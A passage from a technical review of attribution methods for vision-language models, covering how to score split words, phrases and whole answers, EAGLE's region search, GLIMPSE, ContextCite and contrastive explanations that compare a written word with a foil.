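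TAM's weakness on LLaVA-1.5 is surprising because its Obj-IoU for LLaVA-1.5 7B in the original paper was 27.65%, almost the same as for Qwen2-VL-7B (28.13%). The difference between the two measures may explain this, since a single bright patch in the wrong place causes a miss in the pointing game but hardly affects an overlap score. Another possible reason is the treatment of words that the model writes in several pieces.

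TAM's advantage is speed. It took 1.7 seconds per explanation on LLaVA-1.5, compared with 283 seconds for EAGLE. It suits someone who wants a quick look at every word of a description from a recent model, but it is a poor choice for determining whether a region mattered to a particular word.

### Words split into pieces

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may split "umbrella" into "umb" and "rella". The vocabulary then has no vector for the whole word, so a single-token method produces two maps. The first shows which patches match "umb", which could also begin "umber". The second shows which patches match "rella", which hardly ever follows anything except "umb". A patch of red fabric may score well for the first piece and poorly for the second, or the reverse.

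Li and colleagues give a word that is split into several tokens the score of the token whose map best overlaps the object's outline. If three tokens had overlaps of 5%, 31% and 12%, the word would score 31%. This is generous, because a user who has only the photograph has no outline to show which of the three maps is best. Chen and colleagues note that TAM handles only one token at a time, but they do not explain how they obtained a single TAM map for a split word.

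This could account for part of the disagreement over LLaVA-1.5. Its vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, far fewer than Qwen's, so it splits more nouns into pieces. A test that used a fixed piece would expose the resulting damage, which scoring by the best piece would hide. Neither paper reports a separate score for single-token words, which would settle the matter.

Subtraction makes the later pieces of a word even harder to interpret. "Umb" is part of the context for "rella", and the exemption for repeated words doesn't apply because the two tokens differ. After "umb" the model is almost certain to write "rella", so TAM should give the map for "umb" a high weight in the subtraction. If both maps are strong on the umbrella, TAM will remove much of the umbrella from the map for "rella".

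Even a perfect map for "rella" would explain something few people would ask about. The picture mostly affected the first piece of the word, as it did with "Leon" before "ardo" in the painting example. The first piece is therefore usually the better choice for a single-token map, though there is a risk that a fragment like "g" for "giraffe" gives a weak reading on almost any patch. The alternative is to explain all the pieces together, as EAGLE does by adding up their probabilities.

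## How can a phrase, a sentence or a whole answer be attributed?

Someone who asks why the assistant mentioned a red umbrella has several tokens in mind, and a language model computes no single score for all of them. An attribution method has to build that score, and the chain rule of probability provides an exact way to do it. The probability that the model writes a span is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second token given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

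```
log p("a red umbrella" | image, prompt, "A brown dog sits beside")
    = log p("a"        | image, prompt, "A brown dog sits beside")
    + log p("red"      | image, prompt, "A brown dog sits beside a")
    + log p("umbrella" | image, prompt, "A brown dog sits beside a red")
```

One run with teacher forcing gives all three terms. The rule holds for spans of any length, so the log-probability of the whole description is the sum of the log-probabilities of its phrases.

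The score applies to the exact wording rather than the content. If the model could also have written "a crimson umbrella", the probability of "a red umbrella" is lower, although the picture supports both. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, tried scores that better reflect the content. They alter the input, let the model write a new text, and measure how similar it is to the original text. This also works with commercial assistants that return text without probabilities.

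### Four ways to score "a red umbrella"

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) attributes the answers of text-only models to their prompts, using the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities as the target. EAGLE sums the probabilities instead, while Monteiro Paes and colleagues average the log-probabilities over the tokens. A researcher can also map each token separately and keep only the best map, as Li and colleagues do for words that the tokenizer splits.

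These scores can rank the regions of an image differently. In the invented example below, each word is one token, and a tester hides either the umbrella's red canopy or its handle.

| | "a" | "red" | "umbrella" | Sum of log-probabilities | Sum of probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 | -0.84 | 2.30 |
| Canopy hidden | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.80 | -2.75 | 1.70 |
| Handle hidden | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.25 | -2.12 | 1.65 |

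Hiding the canopy lowers the sum of log-probabilities by 1.91 and hiding the handle lowers it by 1.28, so the canopy ranks first. With the sum of probabilities, the losses are 0.60 and 0.65, so the handle ranks first. The rankings differ because a change in log-probability depends on the ratio between the old and new probabilities. "Red" falls to a sixth of its probability when the canopy is hidden, while "umbrella" falls to a little over a quarter when the handle is hidden, even though "umbrella" loses more in absolute terms. Under the best-token rule, the result depends on which token is selected, because the map for "umbrella" puts the handle far ahead and the map for "red" shows only the canopy.

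Dividing a span's log-probability by its number of tokens doesn't change how the regions rank for that span, because it divides every region's loss by the same number. It makes spans of different lengths easier to compare, since longer spans tend to have lower total log-probabilities. It can also change the result of a method that penalises large masks, because dividing the score of a fourteen-token description by 14 makes the same penalty fourteen times as strong relative to the score.

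Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several of these targets on summaries of news articles, testing the explanations made with each target against the others. Explanations based on log-probabilities did well whichever score was used for testing, so the researchers recommend log-probabilities when the model provides them. However, 88 machine-learning practitioners judged explanations based on a text-similarity score to be more faithful than those based on log-probabilities, and preferred them. The participants could only judge which explanation looked right, so the automated tests are better evidence about the model.

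### When do token maps add up?

If a method is linear in its target, explaining the sum of two scores gives the same map as explaining each score separately and adding the maps. Gradients are linear in this sense, and so is removing one region at a time and recording how much the score drops. Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of the other regions, are also linear. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used this property to adapt PartitionSHAP, which produces a separate set of scores for each output token. They added the sets together, which is equivalent to explaining the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

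With a linear method, a researcher can compute each token's map once, then add the maps of the tokens in any phrase or sentence to get its map. *Inseq* (2023), a toolkit for explaining text generators, has functions that merge word-piece scores into word scores and can combine those into sentence scores. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) averages the maps for each written token's logit over the whole answer.

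The sum of the tokens' maps can differ from the map of their summed score if the method first sets negative values in each token's map to zero, as TAM does. If a patch raises the score of "red" by 3 and lowers that of "umbrella" by 2, it gets 1 in the map of the summed score but 3 in the sum of the clipped maps. Taking absolute values has a similar effect. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (2026) sums the log-probabilities of an answer's content tokens, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of that sum, and takes the absolute value of the product. Opposite effects on two words can therefore cancel before the absolute value is taken, but they would add up if the method mapped each word separately and then summed the maps.

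*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a method for text models, defines its target as the joint log-probability of a span but attributes the span by adding up token scores. This sum matches the attribution of the joint target only to the extent that the components of the score are linear. The computation also grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens in the span.

Searches are not linear either. For example, an image might include a patch where a dog's back touches an umbrella. The dog's head contributes 0.5 to "dog" and nothing to "umbrella", the canopy contributes 0.5 to "umbrella" and nothing to "dog", and the shared patch contributes 0.4 to each word. A search for the region with the highest total for both words picks the shared patch, with 0.8. Separate searches for each word rank it second, and adding the ranks leaves all three regions tied at 4. The same problem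 affects the optimised masks of Xing and colleagues, because the best mask for a phrase need not be a combination of the best masks for its words.

### EAGLE's search, step by step

Chen and colleagues presented EAGLE at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2026. To explain the tokens a user selects, it needs only the model's output probabilities. The method works as follows:

1. An algorithm called SLICO divides the image into superpixels, which are small regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. The main experiments appear to use 64 of them.
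2. For a candidate set of regions `S`, EAGLE shows the model only those regions and adds up the probabilities of the selected tokens. This is the insight score, and it measures whether the regions are sufficient for the words.
3. EAGLE then hides `S`, shows everything else, and adds up how far each token's probability lies below 1. This is the necessity score.
4. The search starts with an empty set, tries every region, and keeps the one with the highest total of the two scores. It then tries every remaining region alongside the first, keeps the best, and continues until it has ordered them all.

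In symbols, the objective is

```
F(S) = sum over selected tokens of p(y_t | only S visible, prompt, prefix)
     + sum over selected tokens of [ 1 - p(y_t | S hidden, prompt, prefix) ]
```

In the umbrella example, the necessity scores are 1.30 for the canopy and 1.35 for the handle. Suppose that the three probabilities add up to 1.65 when only the canopy is visible and to 1.58 when only the handle is visible. Adding these sums to the necessity scores gives 2.95 for the canopy and 2.93 for the handle, so EAGLE would choose the canopy first, although the handle has the higher necessity score.

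With 64 regions, the search evaluates 64 candidates in the first round, 63 in the second and so on, for a total of 2,080. Each evaluation needs one image with only `S` visible and another with `S` hidden, so the model probably has to process about 4,160 images. The work grows quadratically with the number of regions. The search is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders an earlier choice, so it may miss a better order.

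The order of the regions is more reliable than the colours of the heat map. In the supplement's pseudocode, the first region gets a score of zero, and each later region gets the previous score minus the change in `F` that it caused. If the second region adds 0.4 to `F` and the third adds nothing, both get -0.4, so the heat map would show them as equally important. This doesn't affect the insertion and deletion tests, which use only the order.

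### How EAGLE compares on whole sentences

Chen and colleagues tested EAGLE on one-sentence captions of COCO photographs. They scored each map twice, first on all the caption's tokens and then on only the sensitive tokens, which are strongly affected by masking the image. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. The table omits the smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL 3B, which showed the same pattern.

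| Model | Method | Insertion, all tokens | Deletion, all tokens | Insertion, sensitive tokens | Deletion, sensitive tokens | Seconds | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.530 | 0.532 | 0.412 | 0.412 | 15 | 37.3 |
| | Xing and colleagues | 0.529 | 0.517 | 0.410 | 0.382 | 36 | 48.2 |
| | EAGLE | 0.597 | 0.455 | 0.534 | 0.281 | 258 | 16.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.561 | 0.546 | 0.447 | 0.421 | 22 | 47.2 |
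| | Xing and colleagues | 0.560 | 0.507 | 0.440 | 0.362 | 63 | 96.9 |
| | EAGLE | 0.701 | 0.460 | 0.634 | 0.299 | 436 | 17.7 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | LLaVA-CAM | 0.612 | 0.624 | 0.495 | 0.510 | 54 | 81.8 |
| | Xing and colleagues | 0.627 | 0.573 | 0.509 | 0.434 | 40 | 60.9 |
| | EAGLE | 0.767 | 0.465 | 0.704 | 0.304 | 804 | 12.5 |

LLaVA-CAM's maps look little better than chance on the two newer models as well. EAGLE leads on both scores everywhere, though its search still gives it an advantage on these tests. Its lead is smaller on questions about images, where less of the answer comes from the picture. With Qwen2.5-VL 7B, EAGLE's insertion score is 0.782 and the next-best method's is 0.751.

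EAGLE needs much less memory because it never computes gradients, but it takes 7 to 20 times as long as Xing and colleagues' method on these captions. It also has to repeat the search for each new span, so at 436 seconds per search, separate maps for three phrases would take about 22 minutes.

Much of that time may be unnecessary. When Chen and colleagues reduced the number of regions from 64 to 36 on Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the search evaluated 666 candidates, about a third as many, but insertion fell only from 0.701 to 0.687 and deletion stayed almost the same (0.460 and 0.459). Their other ablation supports using both parts of the objective. The insight score alone gave an insertion score of 0.698 but a poor deletion score of 0.525, while the necessity score alone gave 0.618 for insertion and 0.461 for deletion.

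### Weighting the tokens of an answer

EAGLE gives every selected token's probability equal weight. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) combines the maps of individual tokens into one map for the answer, but gives some tokens more weight than others.

To make each token's map, GLIMPSE multiplies the model's attention weights by the positive gradients of that token's logit, and accumulates the products over the layers, with more weight on the later ones. It computes the token's relevance to the user's prompt in the same way as its relevance to the image. The final map is then

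```
weight_t   = p_t × a_t / sum over answer tokens k of (p_k × a_k)
answer_map = sum over answer tokens t of weight_t × map_t
```

Here `p_t` is the probability the model assigned to the token, which Shen calls confidence, and `a_t` is the average relevance of the prompt's tokens to that token. The method needs one backward pass for each token of the answer, so it becomes slower as answers get longer.

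Shen tested GLIMPSE with Qwen2.5-VL 32B on open-ended questions from VQA-HAT, a dataset with human attention maps for questions about images. Normalized scanpath saliency measures how many standard deviations the model's map is above its own mean, on average, at the places where human attention was strongest. GLIMPSE scored 1.014 on this measure, and its rank correlation with the human maps was 0.250. The best competing method, an older propagation method that Shen limited to the last 12 layers, had a saliency score of 0.591 and a rank correlation of 0.171 with a plain average of token maps.

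Without either token weight, GLIMPSE scored 0.780 and 0.182. The weights account for a little over half of its lead on the first measure and most of its lead on the second. Confidence contributed more than prompt relevance. Removing confidence alone lowered the saliency score to 0.798, while removing prompt relevance alone lowered it to 0.899.

In tests limited to the top-ranked 30% of patches, GLIMPSE scored 0.424 on insertion (higher is better) and 0.617 on deletion (lower is better). The best rival scored 0.321 and 0.719. The human maps scored 0.502 and 0.589, so people had marked the regions that mattered to the model's answer more accurately than GLIMPSE did.

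These results come from answers to specific questions, and the weights may suit descriptions less well. The prompt "Describe the image" names no object, so relevance to the prompt can hardly separate "umbrella" from "sits". Weighting by confidence may even favour the wrong tokens. In the earlier example with a blurred photograph, the second "dog" was much more likely than "red", so confidence gives it more weight, even though "red" depended far more on the picture. A log-likelihood ratio would give "red" more weight.

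A map of the whole answer can also hide mistakes made with low confidence. In one of Shen's examples, a user asks what is in some dishes, and the model's answer includes noodles that are not there. The map for "noodles" highlights an area with nothing like noodles in it. The model gave the word a low probability, so the word contributes little to the overall map. Shen presents this as an advantage because the error doesn't distort that map. A user who saw only the overall map would have no sign that the noodles were invented, although GLIMPSE also provides the token's own map and score.

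### Attributing statements to a text

A similar problem arises with text-only models when an assistant answers from a long document and a user wants to know which passages led to a particular sentence. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines a statement as any run of consecutive tokens in the answer. The statement's score is the probability of those tokens given the document, the question and the preceding part of the answer, which is the same as the span score above.

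ContextCite divides the document into sentences and creates altered copies, leaving out each sentence with probability one half. For each copy, it computes the probability `p` of the original statement and converts it to `log(p / (1 - p))`, which can take any value and so suits a linear model better than a probability between 0 and 1. It then fits a linear model that predicts this value from the sentences present in the copy. The fitting procedure, LASSO, sets many of the weights to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores.

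Few copies are needed because a statement usually depends on only a handful of sentences. In one example, 32 copies were enough for a document of 98 sentences. In tests on question answering and summarisation, ContextCite with 32 copies matched or outperformed attention weights, gradients, text similarity and removing one sentence at a time.

The same 32 runs can be used to explain every statement in the answer. Each run gives the model's probabilities for all the tokens, so explaining another sentence only requires fitting another linear model. EAGLE can't reuse its runs because the regions it shows next depend on the selected tokens. For a description with many phrases, using one set of randomly masked images and fitting a linear model for each phrase would take much less computation than running EAGLE separately for each one.

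It is less clear whether a linear model would be accurate enough for images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect it to fail when several sources contain the same information, as neighbouring patches of a red canopy do, since removing any one of them changes nothing. They also tried using single words of the document as sources, and suspect that the strong dependencies between words make a linear model less faithful. Large regions, each covering most of an object, would probably suit the method better than small patches.

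They illustrate another limitation with the statements "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The document gives the year of birth, but attributing the second statement may turn up no source, because the first statement is already in the text. The second "dog" in the description has the same problem. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) lets a user include the model's earlier reasoning among the sources, and *Tracing the Evidence* passes credit back to the input through whole reasoning traces.

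### Where does a phrase begin and end?

EAGLE lets a user select a phrase by hand. *Emerging Pixel Grounding in Large Multi-modal Models Without Grounding Supervision* (Cao, Gui and Wang, 2024) selects phrases automatically, using the parser spaCy to extract noun phrases from the finished answer. The method subtracts the whole answer's average attention map from each token's map, then averages the results over each phrase. Segment Anything, a separate model, then outlines the object at the brightest point of the averaged map.

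In detailed descriptions of COCO photographs by LLaVA-1.5, the map's brightest point fell on the right kind of object in 34.0% of cases, compared with 10.5% for random points. On a test of captions with outlined phrases, the method recalled 42.7% of the phrases and their outlines, slightly more than the 40.8% recalled by GLaMM, a model trained for the task. This result is partly due to Segment Anything, which helped produce the outlines. The results show that averaging over a noun phrase gives a usable map, but they don't show whether the highlighted regions caused the words.

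Noun phrases leave out much of a description. A parser that extracts "a red umbrella" and "a brown dog" omits "sits beside". The best map for an object may also come from a phrase other than the one that names it. *PixFoundation* (2025) reports a case where the attention map for "the flame" missed the flame, while the map for "the top", which describes its location, highlighted it. As with the best-token rule, identifying the better phrase required an outline of the object.

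The effect of moving a phrase's boundary depends on how a method combines the tokens. Adding "a" to "red umbrella" doesn't change a sum if the image has no effect on "a", but it can change the result of a voting rule. *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens* (2025) attributes a statement to a document if the document contributes strongly to at least a set percentage of the statement's tokens. If the same rule were applied to image regions with a 50% threshold, a canopy that contributes strongly only to "red" would qualify for "red umbrella" but not for "a red umbrella".

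Starting a span later has a different effect, because it moves words into the prefix. If the span is "umbrella", the prefix already contains "a red", so the map explains only what the picture adds to those words. A span that includes "red" is better for explaining why the description mentions a red umbrella at all.

### Which unit should a user choose?

Attributing a phrase usually comes closest to telling readers what they want to know. A phrase names one thing, includes all the pieces of a split word, and has an attribution map that can be compared with a single place in the picture. A sentence such as "A brown dog sits beside a red umbrella" describes two objects, so its map should cover both. If the map also highlights the wet pavement between them, it can't show whether that patch supported "dog", "beside" or "umbrella".

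A map of the whole answer combines still more, and it can hide errors in ways that better methods won't fix. Suppose the model adds "near a parked car" to the description out of habit when there is no car. If the probability of "car" is the same whatever part of the image is visible, the map looks the same as it would without the invented car. Even when a feature of the picture misled the model, as with the surfboard and the snowboard, the region responsible is one more bright area among those that support the correct words.

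Whole-answer maps are more useful when the answer is short and depends on a single fact, or when a task such as discarding visual tokens needs only an overall ranking of patches.

No published study seems to have compared tokens, phrases, sentences and whole answers as units on the same long descriptions. Chen and colleagues tested both sentences and single words, but only on short captions. Shen used answers to questions, and Cao and colleagues used longer descriptions but scored only noun phrases, against outlines of objects. A suitable test would make maps of one long description using each unit and measure how well each map predicts the drop in a given phrase's probability when image regions are removed. If the sentence map predicted this nearly as well as the phrase map, researchers could skip most of the searches.

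## When is it better to ask why the model wrote this word rather than another?

An attribution map for "a red umbrella" may cover the canopy, the handle and part of a dog in the image. That is little help to a reader who can see the umbrella and only wants to know why the model called it red rather than, say, blue. An attribution method can compare those two words.

Many ordinary why-questions ask why one thing happened rather than another. The philosopher Peter Lipton discussed them in "Contrastive Explanation" (1990) and later in *Making a Difference*, which uses the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years. It doesn't explain why the famine struck India rather than another country with the same drought, though India's failure to store food might. The alternative in such a question is called the foil. According to Lipton,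 a good answer usually gives a cause of the event that has no counterpart in the foil's case.

For an image description, the foil is a wording that the model could have written but didn't. Contrastive attribution explains the difference in score between the wording the model wrote and the foil.

### Subtracting the score of "blue" from the score of "red"

Suppose the model has written "A brown dog sits beside a" and the next word is "red". With `z` for a logit, the softmax formula gives

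```
log p(red)  = z_red  - log( sum over all tokens v of e^(z_v) )
log p(blue) = z_blue - log( sum over all tokens v of e^(z_v) )

log p(red) - log p(blue) = z_red - z_blue
```

The long logarithm cancels because the two words are candidates for the same position in the text, which makes it the same in both lines. The difference between the two words' logits therefore equals the difference between their log-probabilities, even though the logit and the log-probability of "red" alone can give different results. The subtraction also removes the effect of any patch that raises every word's logit by the same amount. Such a patch changes no probability, yet it would look important in a map for the logit of "red".

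The table below gives invented contributions from three patches to the logits of "red" and of two foils, "blue" and "puddle".

| Patch | "red" | "blue" | "puddle" | "red" minus "blue" | "red" minus "puddle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Handle | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Canopy | 3.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Total | 4.5 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |

The handle makes "red" more likely because it is evidence of an umbrella, and a colour word often comes before "umbrella". It helps "blue" just as much, so it doesn't explain why the model wrote "red" rather than "blue". Only the canopy explains that, and its 2.8 logits make "red" about 16 times as likely as "blue". The handle does help explain why the model wrote "red" rather than "puddle", because it led the model to mention the umbrella and not the wet ground.

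Evidence that supports two words equally cancels out when they are compared, but it can still be a cause of the word the model wrote. If these were the only three candidates, hiding the handle would lower the probability of "red" from 0.93 to 0.90 but leave it 16 times as likely as "blue". A map against "blue" is therefore better for a reader who accepts that there is an umbrella but doubts its colour. A reader who wants to know why the description mentions an umbrella at all needs a different object as the foil, or a map for the phrase with no foil.

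### Three ways to compute the difference

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three standard attribution methods to explain why a model predicted one word rather than another, called the foil. They worked only with text. In one example, GPT-2, an early language model, continues the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary map tends to highlight "from", the word just before the prediction, because "from" requires a verb ending in "-ing". With "crying" as the foil, the map highlights "dog", and with "walking" as the foil it highlights "stop".

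In the formulas below, `x_i` is the input vector of token `i`, which for an assistant could be a visual token:

```
gradient norm:     S_i = sum of absolute values of the gradient of (z_red - z_blue) with respect to x_i
gradient × input:  S_i = [ gradient of (z_red - z_blue) with respect to x_i ] · x_i
erasure:           S_i = [ z_red(full) - z_red(without i) ] - [ z_blue(full) - z_blue(without i) ]
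```

The gradient measures how fast the score changes as the input vector changes. With gradient × input or erasure, a researcher can make separate maps for "red" and "blue" and subtract one from the other, provided the maps keep their negative values.

Comparing two words with the gradient norm requires subtracting their gradients before taking absolute values. Suppose a patch's vector has two entries, and the gradients are (2, -1) for "red" and (2, 1) for "blue". Each has an L1 norm of 3, so subtracting the norms gives 0. Subtracting the gradients first gives (0, -2), which has a norm of 2, so the patch does affect the choice. The norm doesn't show which word the patch favours.

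Erasure needs many runs of the model, but adding foils takes almost no extra compute. Each run produces logits for the whole vocabulary, so a researcher who has hidden every region once can compare "red" with any other single token without running the model again.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, compute how much each earlier token contributes to the difference between the logits for "red" and "blue", without using gradients or altering the input. The final hidden state is a sum of vectors added by the layers, and the part that comes from attention splits further into one vector for each earlier token. The dot products of a token's vector with the vocabulary vectors for "red" and "blue" show how much that token added to each logit. Subtracting one from the other gives the token's contribution to the difference.

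Hidden states in the middle layers already mix information from several tokens, so ALTI-Logit estimates the mixture and divides the credit accordingly. In one of the paper's illustrations, two positions add 10 and 4 to a word's logit. The input word "upon" makes up half of the hidden state at the first position and a quarter at the second, so it gets 10 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 = 6.

ALTI-Logit's scores don't add up to the full logit difference because they leave out the direct contributions of each layer's feed-forward network, which transforms each position's vector separately. Applied to an assistant, the method could assign a share of the difference to each visual token, but the map would omit anything the feed-forward networks contributed directly to the choice between "red" and "blue".

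### Does a foil bring out better evidence?

Yin and Neubig tested their contrastive maps on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where a rule of grammar determines which earlier words are evidence for the correct choice. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the evidence for "themselves" over "herself" is "teenagers". They checked how highly each map ranked the evidence for GPT-2 and a similar model, GPT-Neo. Overall, the contrastive maps agreed better with the grammar than ordinary maps, which did not always beat random scores. In most cases, the advantage grew with the distance between the evidence and the predicted word.

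Ferrando and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 and other language models, and their method found the grammatical evidence more reliably than Yin and Neubig's three methods. In one sentence whose subject was "report", their method identified that word as the reason for "has" rather than "have", while the gradient and erasure methods missed it and disagreed with one another.

These tests assume that the model follows the grammar rule. A model might write "have" because of "many" rather than the plural noun after it. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two groups of sentences for this reason.

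Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict which of two words GPT-2 had rated as more likely. The students made 4,000 predictions, some with no explanation and some with one of four kinds of map. GPT-2 had preferred the correct word in exactly half of the cases, so a student who always picked the correct word would have been right only half the time.

| Explanation shown | Correct predictions | Correct when GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
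|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

The percentages fit 800 answers per condition, so the foil added 13 correct answers for gradient × input and 12 for erasure. These gains are small, though Yin and Neubig report that they are statistically significant after allowing for differences between students and between word pairs. When GPT-2 was wrong, the students hardly did better than chance with any explanation. The task also favoured contrastive maps, since the students had to choose between the same two words that those maps compared.

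Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, found almost no benefit from asking why a model chose one answer rather than another when it had only a few possible answers. On reviews labelled positive or negative, contrastive and ordinary maps selected almost the same words, with an agreement score of 0.99 out of 1, because with two classes, evidence for one is also evidence against the other. They also asked people to mark the words that showed a person's medical profession in 100 short biographies. People marked eight words on average when asked why the person was a surgeon, and four when asked why the person was a surgeon rather than, for example, a physician. In the second case they left out "medical degree" because it fits both professions. Yet both kinds of model map agreed about equally well with both kinds of human marking.

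Describing an image is much closer to the cases Yin and Neubig studied, because at each step the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and many of the plausible ones share most of their evidence. This similarity is a reason to expect a foil to help, but only a test on images could confirm it.

### Choosing a foil in a free description

A multiple-choice question comes with foils, the alternatives to compare with the answer, but when an assistant writes freely, someone has to pick one. The survey article *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) cites Lipton's condition that an event and its foil should have a largely similar history, so that the differences stand out. Two words that could follow the same prefix meet this condition fairly well.

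The simplest rule is to compare the word with the model's second most likely token at that point. This leaves the researcher no room to choose, and the token was a real alternative for the model. The comparison may not be informative, though. When the model writes "red" after "beside a" and the second most likely token is "bright", the difference is mostly about phrasing. If that token is "crimson", the map shows what separates two names for nearly the same colour.

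A researcher with a particular question can choose a nearby attribute or object as the foil, or alternative word, such as "blue" for "red" or "balloon" for "umbrella". This choice can change the explanation. Yin and Neubig grouped 10,000 possible foils by the map each one produced. For the target "black", one group contained other colours and another contained words such as "Asian", "Chinese" and "Italian". The model used different parts of the text to separate "black" from each group.

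Grammar limits which words can serve as foils. "Orange" is a sensible foil for "red", but the model has already written "a", and "a orange umbrella" is unlikely whatever the picture shows. The comparison has to start one word earlier, with "a red umbrella" against "an orange umbrella".

If the description contains an error, the correct word is a natural foil. For LLaVA-1.5's false report of a snowboard, the foil would be "surfboard". Evidence that only indicates a board supports both words, so it should cancel out. What remains might be white foam that looks like snow. Patches that favour the correct word get negative scores, so a researcher investigating an error should keep them in the map.

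Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, turned this idea into a procedure for language models that fail standard tests:

1. Four language models each propose the earliest token at which the answer went wrong, and human annotators check the cases where at least two agree.
2. The foil is the highest-ranked alternative that puts the answer back on a correct course when it replaces the wrong token.
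3. The wrong token's logit must exceed the foil's by more than 1, which makes it at least 2.7 times as likely.

The procedure produced a usable pair for 40.7% of failures in mathematics, but for only 17% to 21% in the tests of following instructions, writing code and carrying out long tasks with tools. In most failures, no single token met all the conditions.

When Tan and colleagues had a pair of tokens to compare, the maps were often informative. One prompt forbade commas, but a small model wrote one anyway. In the map comparing the comma with "and", the word "commas" in the instruction should have counted strongly against the comma, but it didn't. In a separate test, hiding an average of about two top-ranked input tokens was enough to change the wrong prediction. Many of the mathematical failures remained unexplained.

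### Comparing phrases of different lengths

For a phrase, the target score is the log-probability of the written span minus that of the foil span, each computed by teacher forcing after the same prefix. The model needs a separate run for each wording. The neat cancellation holds only up to the point where the wordings diverge:

```
log p("red umbrella") - log p("blue umbrella")
    = ( z_red - z_blue )
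    + log p("umbrella" | ... "a red") - log p("umbrella" | ... "a blue")
```

The last two terms have different prefixes, so they don't reduce to a difference of logits. They matter little if "umbrella" is about equally likely after either colour. If the photograph also shows a blue car, "car" may compete strongly with "umbrella" after "blue", so the second line would include evidence about the car.

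Dividing each span's log-probability by its number of tokens does not change how regions rank for a single span, but it can distort a map that compares the span with a foil. Suppose hiding the handle lowers the log-probability of both "a red umbrella" (three tokens) and "a large blue umbrella" (four tokens) by 0.60. The handle scores zero if we subtract the total losses, but 0.05 if we subtract the losses per token (0.20 and 0.15), and that 0.05 comes only from the phrases' different lengths.

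Summed token log-probabilities are a better choice than averages for the map. The foil's extra length lowers its sum, but a constant gap between the two wordings doesn't affect how much each region changes the difference. Averages can still be useful for choosing a foil from candidates of different lengths.

Comparing "a red umbrella" with "a large blue umbrella" mixes a question about colour with one about size, so the foil (the alternative wording) should change only what the reader is asking about. Tan and colleagues leave contrast between whole phrases to future work.

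### Explaining a wrong "Yes" through "No"

Chen and colleagues came close to contrastive attribution when they studied RePOPE, a set of questions about whether an object is present in a photograph. For the questions that a model answered wrongly, they attributed the first token of the answer. When the model had answered "Yes", they ran EAGLE's search with "No" as the target to find the regions that would support the correct answer.

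They then tested whether removing regions from the image corrected the answer, judging by what the model wrote. When at most 10% of the regions could be removed, EAGLE corrected slightly more than twice as many errors as the best rival on LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3.5. In one case, InternVL3.5 failed to recognise a spoon that lay partly under a fork, but found it once the head of the fork was removed.

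"No" is the foil here, but EAGLE's search objective uses only the probability of "No", not the difference between it and the probability of "Yes". This hardly matters if "Yes" and "No" share nearly all the probability, because one can then rise only when the other falls.

Asking why the model wrote "Yes" rather than "No" matters when other openings, such as "There is" or "I", are also likely. Suppose the probabilities are 0.45 for "Yes", 0.15 for "No" and 0.40 for everything else, and a region of the image lowers the probability of the other openings to zero. "Yes" rises to 0.75 and "No" to 0.25. A map for the probability of "No" gives the region credit, although "Yes" is three times as likely as "No" before and after. A map for the logit difference between "Yes" and "No" would give the region a score of zero.

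The correction test is good evidence that the removed regions affected the answer, but weaker evidence that they caused the error, because covering part of a picture may make a model less likely to report any object. Removing regions of the same size from images that the model judged correctly would show how often answers change for that reason.

Other recent work on multimodal models also tends to explain one wording at a time. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) uses pictures that contradict what a model has learned, so every prompt has two competing words. The method takes the gradient of one word's logit at a time and checks whether the gradient concentrates on the object that causes the conflict. *Tracing the Evidence* is likewise meant to attribute a chosen token or span. Nobody seems to have published a test of contrastive attribution on long image descriptions in 2025 or so far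 in 2026.

### Changing the picture instead of the word

A foil can also be a second picture. Lipton compares explanation with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two cases that differ in only one relevant circumstance. He admits that his account works smoothly only when both cases exist. With a foil word, there is only one case, the text the model wrote, but a pair of images provides two.

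Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, built such pairs from existing photo collections. In one pair, the first picture shows a puppy lying on grass and the second shows a goat doing the same. The model has to choose between the two animals in one word. The researchers run it on the goat picture, replace some of its internal states with those from the puppy picture, and measure how much the difference between the two answers' logits changes. This procedure, called activation patching, shows which parts of the network carry the information that distinguishes the pictures.

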